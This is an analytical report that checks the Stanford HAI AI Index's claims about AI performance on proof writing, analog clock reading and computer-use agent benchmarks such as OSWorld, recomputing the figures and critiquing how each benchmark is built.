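Most of these models were worse at proving things than at finding answers. The middle column is better evidence of this than the last, where scores could also be lower because the advanced problems are mostly new and some are very hard. Four of the five models scored lower on basic proofs than on short answers, and DeepSeek-R1's score was less than half as high. Difficulty and novelty can't easily explain those gaps. The basic problems should be easier than the short-answer ones, 115 of which are at the level of the hardest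 olympiad problems. Most of the basic problems are also versions of existing ones, which should help a model that has seen the originals in training.

A model can reach a right answer by spotting a pattern in small cases or guessing well, but in a proof it has to show that the pattern always holds. Gemini Deep Think, the exception in the table, scored higher on basic proofs than on short answers, so the gap is not inherent to language models.

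Some models also did much better on problems they might have seen. The "heavy" version of xAI's Grok 4 scored 76.2% on the six problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad and 11.1% on the 18 new ones. Gemini Deep Think scored 69.0% and 61.1%. Six problems are too few for precise comparisons, but a gap of 65 points is hard to attribute to chance. Luong and colleagues suspect that Grok was overfitted, meaning too closely fitted to familiar problems.

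The range from 7.1% to 91.9% reflects differences between models, not the unevenness of any one of them. The low end may be unusual, since the older GPT-5 scored 20.0% on the leaderboard that Luong and colleagues keep, nearly three times as much as GPT-5.1. The top three systems in the Index's chart are all from Google, whose researchers created the benchmark and used it while developing Gemini Deep Think. The olympiad medal makes it unlikely that the high scores come only from tuning to the benchmark, but Google's lead over other companies' models may be exaggerated.

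Proofs are also difficult to grade. Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its average scores for 14 public models closely followed the human experts' scores, with a correlation of 0.93 on the advanced problems. Stanford HAI concludes that automatic grading could be a reasonable stand-in for human grading. It is reasonable for ranking models, because errors on individual proofs partly cancel out over 30 problems, but less so for judging a single proof. The grader sometimes missed serious logical errors or penalized correct solutions that took an unusual route. When models had to sort proofs into four grades without a reference solution, the best model, o3, chose the right grade only 54.0% of the time. For short answers, a similar automatic grader agreed with people 98.9% of the time.

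### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

The Index also covers two tests designed to stay difficult for longer. The first is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam has 2,500 public questions from dozens of academic subjects, though the Index gives the number as 2,700. The questions are either multiple-choice or short-answer. The best accuracy rose from under 10% in 2024 to 38.3% in 2025.

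By November 2026 the score had nearly doubled again. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Part of the rise may come from the model's access to tools, which gives it an advantage over models that must answer unaided.

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems that can take experienced mathematicians hours or days to solve. The Index reports that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest tier, rose from almost zero in 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro's 31.3% at the end of 2025.

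In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, but had expected only 32% by the end of the year. The 94% is directly comparable with the Index's 31.3% only if it is also for Tier 4, because models solve more of the problems in the lower tiers. Even on the easier tiers, 94% would be far above what seemed likely when Epoch AI wrote *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. At that point, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch AI judged about 20% to be beyond the models of the time.

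Both tests score final answers. Luong and colleagues consider this a weakness because a system can get good at guessing answers without reasoning soundly. High scores on FrontierMath therefore could not show whether AI had caught up with people at proofs.

### The proofs of November 2026

Much stronger evidence came when AI proved two theorems that no person had proved. On November 20, 2026, news broke that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the greatest unsolved problem in their field.

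Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, which have similar formulas. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of even a very large matrix. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix, so no comparably fast method exists for it.

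Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions in Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In 2024, people had to translate school-level contest problems into Lean before AI could start on them. Software checks each step of a Lean version, which avoids the grading problem Luong and colleagues ran into.

Given these results, Stanford HAI's statement that leading models perform well below humans at rigorous proofs is out of date. The statement was already hard to reconcile with Aletheia's 91.9% in the same chapter. The description of theorem proving as "one of the hardest tasks for AI systems" is also out of date if it means that the best systems are especially weak at proofs.

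Stanford HAI's more cautious claim, that most models are much better at giving answers than at writing proofs, may still be true. The model that proved the Riemann hypothesis is not publicly available, and models from the same few months had enormously different scores on IMO-ProofBench. The proof of a famous theorem also does not establish a success rate, since failed attempts at other theorems usually go unreported.

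## Reading analog clocks

The clock scores in the Index come from ClockBench, a benchmark that the technologist Alek Safar launched in September 2025. Safar designed 36 clock faces and made five clocks from each, for a total of 180 clocks, which the Index mistakenly describes as 180 designs. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, the faces mix Roman and Arabic numerals, and some have mirrored layouts, unusual orientations or colorful backgrounds. Some clocks have a second hand or a calendar, while others have only an hour hand. Safar keeps the full set private to keep it out of AI training data.

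Each clock has four questions, for a total of 720. In the first, the model has to decide whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, report the hours and minutes, along with the seconds and date if the clock shows them. In the other three, according to ClockBench's page, the model has to change that time by adding or subtracting minutes or hours, turning one of the hands by a given angle, or converting from New York summer time to the time in another part of the world.

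Of the 180 clocks, 37 show impossible times. For example, an hour hand cannot point straight at the 3 while the minute hand points at the 6, because at half past three the hour hand should be halfway to the 4.

When a model read a clock correctly, it almost always answered the follow-up questions about time calculations, hand turns and time zones correctly too, The Decoder reported. The models therefore struggle mainly with reading the time from the image, and the scores in the Index cover only that first question.

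### Scores from September 2025 to September 2026

At the launch, Safar compared 11 models with five people. The people scored 89.1% and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%. Four months later the top score was 39.4%, as Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* reported, and in March 2026 it was 50.6%. By September 2026 it had reached 66.7%, according to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026).

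| Date | Top model | Score | Clocks read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 19 of 143 |
| January 2026 | Qwen 3-VL 235B Instruct | 39.4% | 71 of 180 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 High | 50.6% | 91 of 180 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 66.7% | 120 of 180 |

The clock counts in the last column are calculated from the percentages. The scoring seems to have changed after the launch, because the launch scores of 10.5%, 8.4%, 4.2% and 0.7% correspond to whole numbers of clocks out of 143, the number that show a possible time, but not out of 180. The later scores fit 180. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 18.9% on the later leaderboard, or 34 clocks, which is what it would get if it had correctly rejected 15 impossible clocks as well as reading 19 correctly. The fairest starting point for the rise is therefore probably 18.9%, not 13.3%.

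If rejecting an impossible clock now counts as a correct answer, a model could score 20.6% (37 of 180) by calling every clock impossible. Claude Opus 4.6, at the low end of the chart, scored 8.9% (16 clocks), less than half that score. At the launch, xAI's Grok 4 came close to this strategy, calling 114 of the 180 clocks impossible and reading only one of the others correctly.

The same arithmetic shows which of Stanford HAI's two figures for GPT-5.4 High is right. The text and chart on clock reading give 50.6%, while the chapter's highlights give 50.1%. Out of 180 clocks, 90 is 50.0% and 91 is 50.6%, so 50.1% is impossible. The human figures, 90.7% in the chart and 90.1% in the text, are harder to check because an average over five people can take many more values. ClockBench's page gives 90.7%. The 90.1% may be a mistake for the launch figure of 89.1%, because Stanford HAI says its figure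 is for "correctly formatted" clocks, as the launch figure apparently was.

Half a percentage point is much smaller than the sampling error. For a score of 50.6% on 180 clocks, the standard error is √(0.506 × 0.494 / 180), or about 3.7 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 43% to 58%. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the clocks come in groups of five with the same face, and a model that misreads one clock in a group is likely to misread the others. Even so, the rise from 91 clocks to 120 between March and September is too big to be luck. GPT-5.6 Sol Max reached 74% of the human baseline, up from 56% for GPT-5.4 High.

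The gap has narrowed a lot, but 24 points remain, so Illingworth overstates the progress in saying that it "shut" once someone had turned clock reading into a benchmark. Illingworth's explanation for the progress is still plausible. A clock face has a right answer, and anyone can generate as many labeled examples as they like, so clock reading is convenient to train on once a low score has become embarrassing.

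Stanford HAI pairs the clock result with the olympiad gold medal, but the two results come from different models. Gemini Deep Think, which won the medal, does not appear in the Index's clock chart.

### How large the errors were

On misread clocks, the median error was three minutes for people and ranged from one hour to about three hours across the models. The weakest models did no better on these clocks than random guessing, which gives a median error of three hours because a guess on a 12-hour dial is equally likely to be off by anything from zero to six hours.

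These medians are from the launch, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model. Stanford HAI reports them directly after GPT-5.4 High's score, so they appear to describe newer models. People sometimes made big mistakes too. Their average error was 47 minutes, so far above the median that some of their readings must have been hours off.

### The steps in reading a clock

A reader first has to find the dial and work out which way up it is. The next step is to tell the hands apart, usually by length and thickness. Then the reader has to judge each hand's angle clockwise from 12 and convert it. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute and the hour hand 30 degrees an hour, so:

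minutes = angle of the minute hand / 6

hours = angle of the hour hand / 30, rounded down

The last step is to check that the positions of the hour and minute hands are consistent. At *h* hours and *m* minutes, the hour hand should be 30*h* + *m*/2 degrees clockwise from 12.

At ten minutes to three, the minute hand is at 300 degrees, and 300 / 6 = 50 minutes. The hour hand is at 85 degrees, and 85 / 30 is about 2.83, so the hour is 2. The table shows what happens when one step goes wrong.

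| Mistake | Reading of 2:50 | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Minute hand judged 6 degrees too far on | 2:51 | 1 minute |
| Hour hand judged 6 degrees too far on | 3:50 | 1 hour |
| Hands swapped | 10:14 | 4 hours 36 minutes |

A 6-degree misjudgment of the minute hand changes the reading by only a minute, but the same misjudgment of the hour hand at 2:50 can change it by an hour, because the hour hand is only 5 degrees short of the 3. The final check would catch this error. At 3:50 the hour hand should be at 115 degrees, 24 degrees from where the reader thinks it is, while at 2:50 it should be at 85, only 6 degrees away. A reader who always picks the hour that fits best can misjudge the hour hand by almost 15 degrees and still get the hour right.

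The check is much less useful for catching swapped hands. At 10:14 the hour hand should be at 307 degrees, and the hand the reader has mistaken for it is at 300, so the reader would have to measure angles to within a few degrees to notice the error. The rest of the reading therefore depends on telling the hands apart by their looks.

Both mistakes occur in practice. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, an informal blog test with only eight clocks, records Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading 7:45 as 8:45. At 7:45 the hour hand is 7.5 degrees short of the 8. The model also read 2:35 as 7:15, which is the time you get by swapping the hands and treating the short one, between the 2 and the 3, as pointing at the 3. Telling the model about its mistakes did not fix them, and it was still stuck on 5:50 after 14 turns of coaching.

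*A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that extracts information from scanned cognitive tests, including one in which the patient draws a clock. In one drawing the two hands were about the same length, and the model swapped them, answering 4:00 when the expected answer was 12:20. It is hard to say whether this was a mistake. If the hands pointed straight at the 12 and the 4, then 4:00 fits the drawing better, since at 12:20 the hour hand should be 10 degrees past the 12. In another drawing a hand pointed between two numbers, and the model read 11:15 as 10:15.

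### Seeing or calculating

Reading an analog clock takes both looking and arithmetic, and a University of Edinburgh study makes it fairly clear that the looking is the problem. *Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) tested seven models on 62 clocks in six styles and on calendars for ten different years, with questions such as which weekday the 153rd day falls on. OpenAI's o1 answered 80% of the calendar questions correctly but read only three clocks exactly right. The best clock reader, Gemini 2.0, got 14 right, or 22.6%.

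The simplest clocks in the study were set exactly on the hour, so reading them took almost no calculation. All seven models misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, and more than 70% of the readings across all twelve hours were wrong. Only one model missed 12:00, the only time in the set when both hands point the same way. Confusing the hands doesn't change that reading, which may explain the better result, but 12:00 may also just be a common guess.

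The study counted an answer as correct only if it matched the displayed time exactly, but the models' average errors were too large to be near misses. Random guesses about the hour would be off by three hours on average. Meta's Llama 3.2-Vision, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and a small model called MiniCPM were off by 3.02 to 3.06 hours. Their guesses about the minute were a little better than chance. Some models repeatedly gave one default time whatever the picture showed. Removing the second hand did not help, so Saxena and colleagues infer that the models have a basic difficulty finding the hands and judging angles.

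ClockBench's early results also suggest that many of the errors are visual. Accuracy fell to 3.2% on clocks with Roman numerals and 4.5% on those with numerals arranged in a circle. It was highest, at 23.6%, on clocks with only an hour hand. Part of the reason is that Safar accepted larger errors on those clocks, but they also have no other hand to confuse with the hour hand.

At first, more reasoning in words did not help. In an early 2026 version of the leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and 14.4% in its "Thinking" version, which reasons at length first. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which reasons far more, scored 11.1%. Safar guessed that the test requires models to reason about the image itself, whereas they reason in text. The later leaders, GPT-5.4 High and GPT-5.6 Sol Max, fit this pattern less neatly because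 both reason extensively. Either the extra reasoning has become more useful or better vision has made up for its drawbacks.

### Missing training images or trouble combining cues

Most photographs of clocks and watches on the internet show about ten past ten, the customary time in advertisements, so a model trained on them will have seen few examples of a time like 4:35. Fu, González and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* that this is probably why models cannot read clocks.

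They tested the idea by fine-tuning GPT-4o, or training it further, on computer-drawn clocks set to times from all around the dial. Before this training, the model's answers had almost no relation to the real time. Afterwards, they were close to the correct times on new clocks from the same set. This is good evidence that training on the right images helps, but the new clocks looked just like the training clocks.

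So they tried GPT-4.1, which could already read these standard clocks, on two variations. In one, they bent the dial out of shape, like Salvador Dalí's melting watches. In the other, they made the hands thinner and added arrowheads. They tested the model on 150 clocks of each type, before and after fine-tuning.

| Type of clock | Average error before | Average error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
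| Standard | 3.9 minutes | 34 seconds | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 23 minutes | 13 minutes | 43% |
| Thin hands with arrowheads | 62 minutes | 48 minutes | 22% |

The thin hands hurt the model's accuracy more than the distorted dial did, although the distorted dial looks like the bigger change to a person. Fu and colleagues found that the model used thickness to tell the hands apart. It never confused them on the standard clocks, but it did on 45 of the clocks with thin hands. Its average error on those 45 was 2 hours 48 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes on the 99 where it got the hands right. They excluded six unclear cases. The 45 clocks account for about 84% of the total error.

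The researchers conclude that the model memorized patterns instead of learning to tell the time. The poor results on unusual clocks are weaker evidence for this than they look. According to the preprint, the fine-tuning used 300 samples from each of the sets, which appears to mean that the model had practiced on distorted dials and thin hands too. If so, the remaining errors could mean that 300 examples are too few, and not simply that the model failed to apply a skill to something new. Stanford HAI, citing the journal version of the study, reports that models trained on 5,000 images still did badly on real photographs and on clocks with unfamiliar features, which is better evidence that the skill carried over poorly to new kinds of clocks.

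The Index's account of the cause differs from the preprint's. Stanford HAI writes that the difficulty "springs less from training data" than from how models combine several visual cues. It bases this on the observation that when a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also got worse at judging their directions.

The numbers behind that pattern are weaker evidence than they seem. On clocks where GPT-4.1 confused the hands, its average error was 84 degrees for the hour hand and 81 for the minute hand. But a swap alone would produce errors of about that size. A model that saw both directions perfectly but swapped the hands would be off by the angle between them, which averages 90 degrees over all possible times. The second hand is better evidence, because swapping the other two should not affect its error, which averaged 25 degrees on those clocks and 5 on the others. However, the model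 may sometimes have mixed up the second hand too.

A better argument comes from the 99 clocks on which the model did not confuse the hands. Its reading of the hour hand was still off by 7.3 degrees, compared with 2.4 on standard clocks. To test whether thin hands are just harder to see, Fu and colleagues made 60 pictures with a single normal hour hand and 60 with a single thin one, and asked which of the 60 tick marks the hand pointed to. The errors were similar, at 6.5 degrees for the normal hand and 8.1 for the thin one. Fu and colleagues take these results to mean that when the model is uncertain about one part of a picture, it reads the rest less accurately.

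This would support Stanford HAI's reading, but the model made larger errors when placing a single normal hand (6.5 degrees) than when placing the same kind of hand on a full clock (2.4 degrees), even though the single-hand picture was simpler. Naming a tick mark was evidently an unfamiliar task. Because the model did badly even with normal hands, the test shows little about how thin hands affect its performance on a familiar task.

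The two accounts are also less opposed than the Index suggests. Fu and colleagues suspect that the model relied on thickness because its training images were not diverse enough. If so, the missing images explain why it had trouble combining cues, since training only on clocks with thick hour hands would not teach a model that length matters more.

The best evidence that training images matter comes from *It's About Time*, in which Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2021) trained a small neural network only to read clocks. They used computer-drawn clocks of many designs and added shadows, visual defects and slanted camera angles. The network then correctly read between 77% and 80% of the clocks in three sets of real images. The clocks differ from ClockBench's, so the scores can't be compared directly. But the result shows that synthetic images, if varied enough, can teach a network to read real clocks,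 a task the leading general models had trouble with four years later. The network's design also suits the task, with one part that straightens the picture of the clock and another that picks one of the 720 possible times. The result therefore does not show that images alone would be enough for a language model.

### Gauges and other dials

Models also have trouble reading instruments with a single needle, so confusing the hands is not the whole problem. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín et al., 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on videos of three instruments: a circular gauge, a linear gauge and a Vernier scale, which has a second, sliding scale for fine measurements. The models had only a limited ability to follow the needle and make sense of the scale, and the researchers judged them too unreliable for safety monitoring.

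A linear gauge has no hour hand to mistake for a minute hand, so these models must have had other difficulties, such as locating a pointer or working out what the marks mean. The gauges were also moving, which makes them harder to read than a still picture, so the result may reflect difficulty with video as much as difficulty with dials.

The Decoder mentions an earlier Chinese study in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges. The same model scores 5% on ClockBench. A large part of ClockBench's difficulty therefore comes from its choice of clocks, so the score is probably not a good guide to whether a model can read the clock on a kitchen wall.

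### Image generators and ten past ten

Image generators provide another sign of how lopsided clock images are. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image models for three clocks in a row without specifying a time, and 72% of the dials showed ten past ten. When the request gave three other times in digits, the 20 current models got all three clocks right in only 34% of the pictures. Describing each hand's position in words did no better, but attaching a simple drawing of the right positions raised the figure to 75%. In a trial run, a few pictures had the requested time printed on the dial while the hands still showed 10:10.

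Drawing a clock is a different task from reading one, and Cazzaniga did not test where the habit comes from. But the advertising photographs seem the most likely source, and vision-language models learn from much of the same internet data.

### The newest models as clock readers

By late 2026 researchers were using language models to read clocks, which would have been pointless a year earlier. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to check whether their image generator drew clocks at the requested times. They chose these models because of their ClockBench scores. They did not fully trust language models with precise geometry, so they also used the dedicated clock-reading network from *It's About Time* and three human readers.

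The table shows how often each reader's answer put both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time. For the minute hand, 6 degrees is one minute.

| Reader | Quarter hours (such as 7:15) | Other times (such as 7:18) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Dedicated network | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| People (on 100 of the images) | 75.3% | not tested |

These are not accuracy scores, because a mismatch can come from an error in either generating or reading the image. The difference between the columns is more informative. The dedicated network's readings matched the requested time just as often at odd minutes as at quarter hours. The network was not given the requested time and is very unlikely to have matched it by mistake in more than three quarters of the images, so the generator must have drawn most of them correctly. By the one-minute standard, GPT-5.6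 Sol therefore misread at least 27% of the images with odd minutes (77.6 − 50.7), and Claude Opus 5 at least 31%.

Rounding could explain some of this. A model that reads 7:18 as 7:20 fails, though many people would give the same answer. But rounding to the nearest five minutes would typically add only about 5 degrees to the average error over the two hands. The average error was about 7 degrees higher at other times than at quarter hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 10 degrees higher for Claude Opus 5, so both must have made worse mistakes as well. The two models also had to answer with only the time, under a tight output limit, which may have kept them from doing their best.

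At quarter hours, GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the human readers. Models seem to have mostly stopped misreading plain clocks at round times, and Cazzaniga's study, which used even newer models, supports this. GPT-6.1 Sol and versions of Claude 5.5 read 1,799 generated pictures, reporting where each hand pointed rather than the time. In the main study, the models agreed on the category of 96% of the dials, such as "correct", "10:10" or "hands swapped".

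As Cazzaniga warns, two readers can agree and both be wrong. The categories were also broad, and so many dials showed ten past ten that agreement was often easy. The results for two OpenAI image models, GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst, are stronger evidence that the readers were accurate. When the request included times, the final verdict was that all 486 dials in these models' pictures were correct. The readers did not know which times Cazzaniga had requested, so they could not have reached that result without reading the dials properly. But these were clean, well-lit clocks with ordinary numerals, set to only three times, and a reading passed if the minute hand was within five minutes.

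Models therefore still misread clocks, though much less often than the Index describes. In September 2026 the best model on ClockBench got a third of the clocks wrong, while people got about a tenth wrong. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap. Fu and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would soon fix clock reading, because labeled images of clocks are so easy to generate. They were more worried about tasks for which nobody can generate thousands of training images, such as interpreting unusual medical images.

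## Carrying out tasks on a computer

An agent operating a computer also has to read images, because it usually sees the screen as a series of screenshots. It then has to act on what it sees, often many times in a row. OSWorld, the benchmark behind the Index's figure of 66.3%, tests both abilities. Researchers from the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions released it in April 2024.

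### One task from start to finish

Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *OSWORLD*, describe a bookkeeping task that has four stages:

1. A setup program prepares a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. It puts a spreadsheet and pictures of receipts on the desktop and opens the spreadsheet, so the agent starts in the middle of someone's work.
2. The agent receives an instruction, which begins "Please update my bookkeeping sheet with the recent transactions from the provided folder".
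3. The agent gets a view of the screen and replies with a command, such as `click(300, 540)` to click at that point. The virtual machine carries out the command and sends back a new view. This repeats until the agent outputs DONE, or FAIL if it considers the task impossible, or until it runs out of steps. The first experiments allowed 15 steps.
4. A script copies the finished spreadsheet out of the virtual machine and compares its cells with those of a correct version.

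The script checks only the final spreadsheet, so the agent can get there by any route.

OSWorld has 369 tasks, 268 in a single application and 101 that combine several. One task is to delete the cookies that Amazon has saved in the browser. Another is to find the email addresses of people who have not paid their tuition and add them to a draft reminder. All 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, although Stanford HAI writes that OSWorld tests agents "across operating systems". Another 43 tasks run on Windows, but they are adapted copies outside the main set.

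Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature the software lacks, and the correct response to these is FAIL. An agent that answered FAIL to every task would therefore score 8.1%.

The preprint *OSWorld* (2024) reports that computer science students completed 267 of the tasks, or 72.36%. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. Their scores by type of task ranged only from 70.5% on everyday programs such as the browser to 75.0% on operating-system tasks.

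GPT-4's scores varied much more than the students' did, so the frontier was already jagged within this one benchmark. GPT-4 completed 26.5% of the tasks in an image editor and a code editor but only 3.6% of those in office software, while the students completed 73.5% and 71.8%. On tasks that combine several applications, GPT-4 completed 3.0%.

### From 12% to 66.3%

Stanford HAI writes that accuracy on OSWorld rose "from roughly 12% to 66.3%", but its chart starts near 5%. Both starting points come from the same experiments in 2024. GPT-4 scored 12.24% when it received a text list of the items on the screen instead of a picture. With screenshots alone, the best model was Google's Gemini Pro Vision, which scored 5.80%, less than it would have scored by giving up on every task. The chart probably starts from a screenshot-only result, which is also the fairer starting point because the leading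 models now work from screenshots.

The table shows scores during the rise and after it. Most of the later scores come from company announcements or from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's official results.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Gemini Pro Vision, screenshots only | 5.8% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4, text list of screen items | 12.2% |
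| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1, an agent program from Salesforce and two universities | 60.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts per task | 72.6% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Anthropic announced the 66.3% result with Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, as Neural Intelligence's *Claude Opus 4.5* reported, so the Index's chart correctly plots it under 2025. Some summaries of the Index date it to March 2026, probably because the Index's section on agents opens with a note that the results reflect early 2026 unless otherwise stated.

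Two models had already scored higher than the students when the Index came out in April with the statement that agents were within six points of human performance. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 72.7%, and GPT-5.4 reached 75% in March, according to heise online's *GPT-5.4*.

The starting and final scores also come from different versions of the test. XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, repaired many of the tasks in July 2025. Agents now also usually get up to 100 steps, which can raise their scores considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

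Most of the rise still reflects better models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL scored only 5.0% on the repaired tasks with 100 steps, so repairing the tasks and allowing more steps did not make the test easy. Even with the original limit of 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than seven times as high as the best screenshot-only model of 2024.

### What an OSWorld score measures

Many of the computer-use tasks don't require much clicking through menus and windows. Epoch AI reviewed the tasks and found that an agent could do about 15% of them, such as forcing a frozen program to quit, with only a terminal (a window for typing commands). In another 30%, the agent could replace much of the clicking with a short program. For example, one task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which takes a few lines of Python. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes downloaded software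 packages for editing spreadsheets even though its setup had no tool for running code.

A correct spreadsheet is equally good for a user whether the model made it by writing code or by navigating the screen. But a higher OSWorld score could mean that a model has become better at programming rather than at navigating a screen. This limits how well OSWorld can test whether the weakness seen in clock reading carries over to office work.

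Some tasks mainly test whether the agent can guess what the instruction means. One asks it to align "the first textbox" to the right on one slide, to the center on another and to the left on a third. It is unclear whether to move the box or the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box is part of a group. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair.

Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the tasks, because the students completed the other 72%. But they may have guessed correctly on many ambiguous tasks, so the true share could be higher.

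According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the tasks have serious faults. Some grading scripts are too strict. One task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but its script also requires pickup and return at noon, which the instruction does not mention. Other scripts are too lenient. One task asks the agent to zoom out of a spreadsheet a little, and the agent passes even if it makes the cells too small to read.

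Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change at any time. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists sites that had started blocking automated visitors or asking them to prove they were human. Speedtest.net, which measures internet speed, had removed the export button that one task required.

OSWorld-Verified is the repaired version of OSWorld. About ten people spent two months working through some 300 reported problems. For a task that asks the agent to join two data files, the new scoring script accepts any reasonable way of handling the header rows. XLANG Lab had marked the task of changing a code editor's background as impossible until a model did it by installing an extension.

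XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the scripts and reworded instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI says the July update changed most of the instructions and later updates changed another 10%. In either case, a model's score can rise because a task has become fairer, even if the model has not improved.

The score must also reflect either partial credit, which some scripts award, or an average of several runs, so it is not quite a share of tasks completed. No whole number of tasks comes to 66.3% of the full 369, or of the 361 left when testers drop eight that need Google Drive.

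### Above the human baseline

By August 2026, 15 systems in the official results had scored above the students' 72.36%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, the highest of any model working without an added agent program, and an agent program from the company Intelligence Indeed scored 90.2%. About a tenth of OSWorld's tasks are faulty, so scores this high are probably close to the maximum.

These systems have passed the human baseline, but that baseline is low because the students who set it were new to the programs. Their 72% also comes from the original tasks, and XLANG Lab still used it after the repairs. Clearer instructions and fairer scripts would presumably have raised the students' scores too.

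Whether a model scores above the human baseline can depend on its setup. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, then 74.0% after a new setting let the same model see screenshots at full resolution. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 66.3% in the Index, reached 74.5% in February 2026 inside an agent program from Lenovo that could run code. Both gains are larger than the six-point gap between the best model in the Index and people.

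### Other agent tests in the Index

Stanford HAI reports results from several other agent benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Earlier score | Score in the Index | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solves computer security puzzles | 15% (2024) | 93% | none given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Does a developer's tasks by typing commands | 20% (February 2025) | 77.3% | none given |
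| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches and files | about 20% (January 2025) | 74.5% | 92% |
| WebArena | Finds information and changes content on websites | about 15% (2023) | 74.3% | 78.2% |
| τ-bench | Serves customers while following company rules | none given | 70.2% | none given |
| OSWorld | Uses desktop programs | about 12% (2024) | 66.3% | 72.4% |

Agents' results on Cybench and τ-bench fit the idea of a jagged frontier. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles, and the first people to solve the hardest one needed almost 25 hours. Agents solved 93% of the puzzles, but on τ-bench, the customer-service test, they handled only about 70% of customers correctly.

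The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the percentages depend on which tasks each benchmark's makers chose. Cybench's puzzles come from competitions, and solutions to such puzzles often appear online, so some solutions may have been in the models' training data and raised their scores.

τ-bench itself shows how much the choice of tasks matters. GPT-5.2 scored 69.9% on the version in the Index, from which Stanford HAI concludes that conversations with tools and rules remain difficult for the best models. OpenAI reports 98.7% for the same model on the telecom section of τ²-bench, a later version. OpenAI ran that test itself, but a difference of almost 29 points is too large to put down to a favorable setup alone.

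OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 show how uneven a single agent can be. The model scored 98.9% on the telecom test, 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified and 54.6% on Toolathlon, where tasks require many tools in sequence, such as collecting assignments from emails, grading them and recording the results. Its web browsing scores also varied widely by test, with 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web and 67.3% on WebArena-Verified.

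Stanford HAI says that WebArena has the smallest remaining gap between agents and people, about four points. That depends on the human baseline of 78.2%. OSWorld reports that its own human testers completed 88% of the 100 WebArena tasks they were given. Against that baseline, the gap would be about 14 points, more than twice the gap on OSWorld.

### How small errors add up

If an agent has probability *p* of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, its chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

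| Number of steps | Chance of success at 98% per step | Chance of success at 99.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89% | 97% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% |
| 30 | 55% | 86% |
| 318 | 0.2% | 20% |

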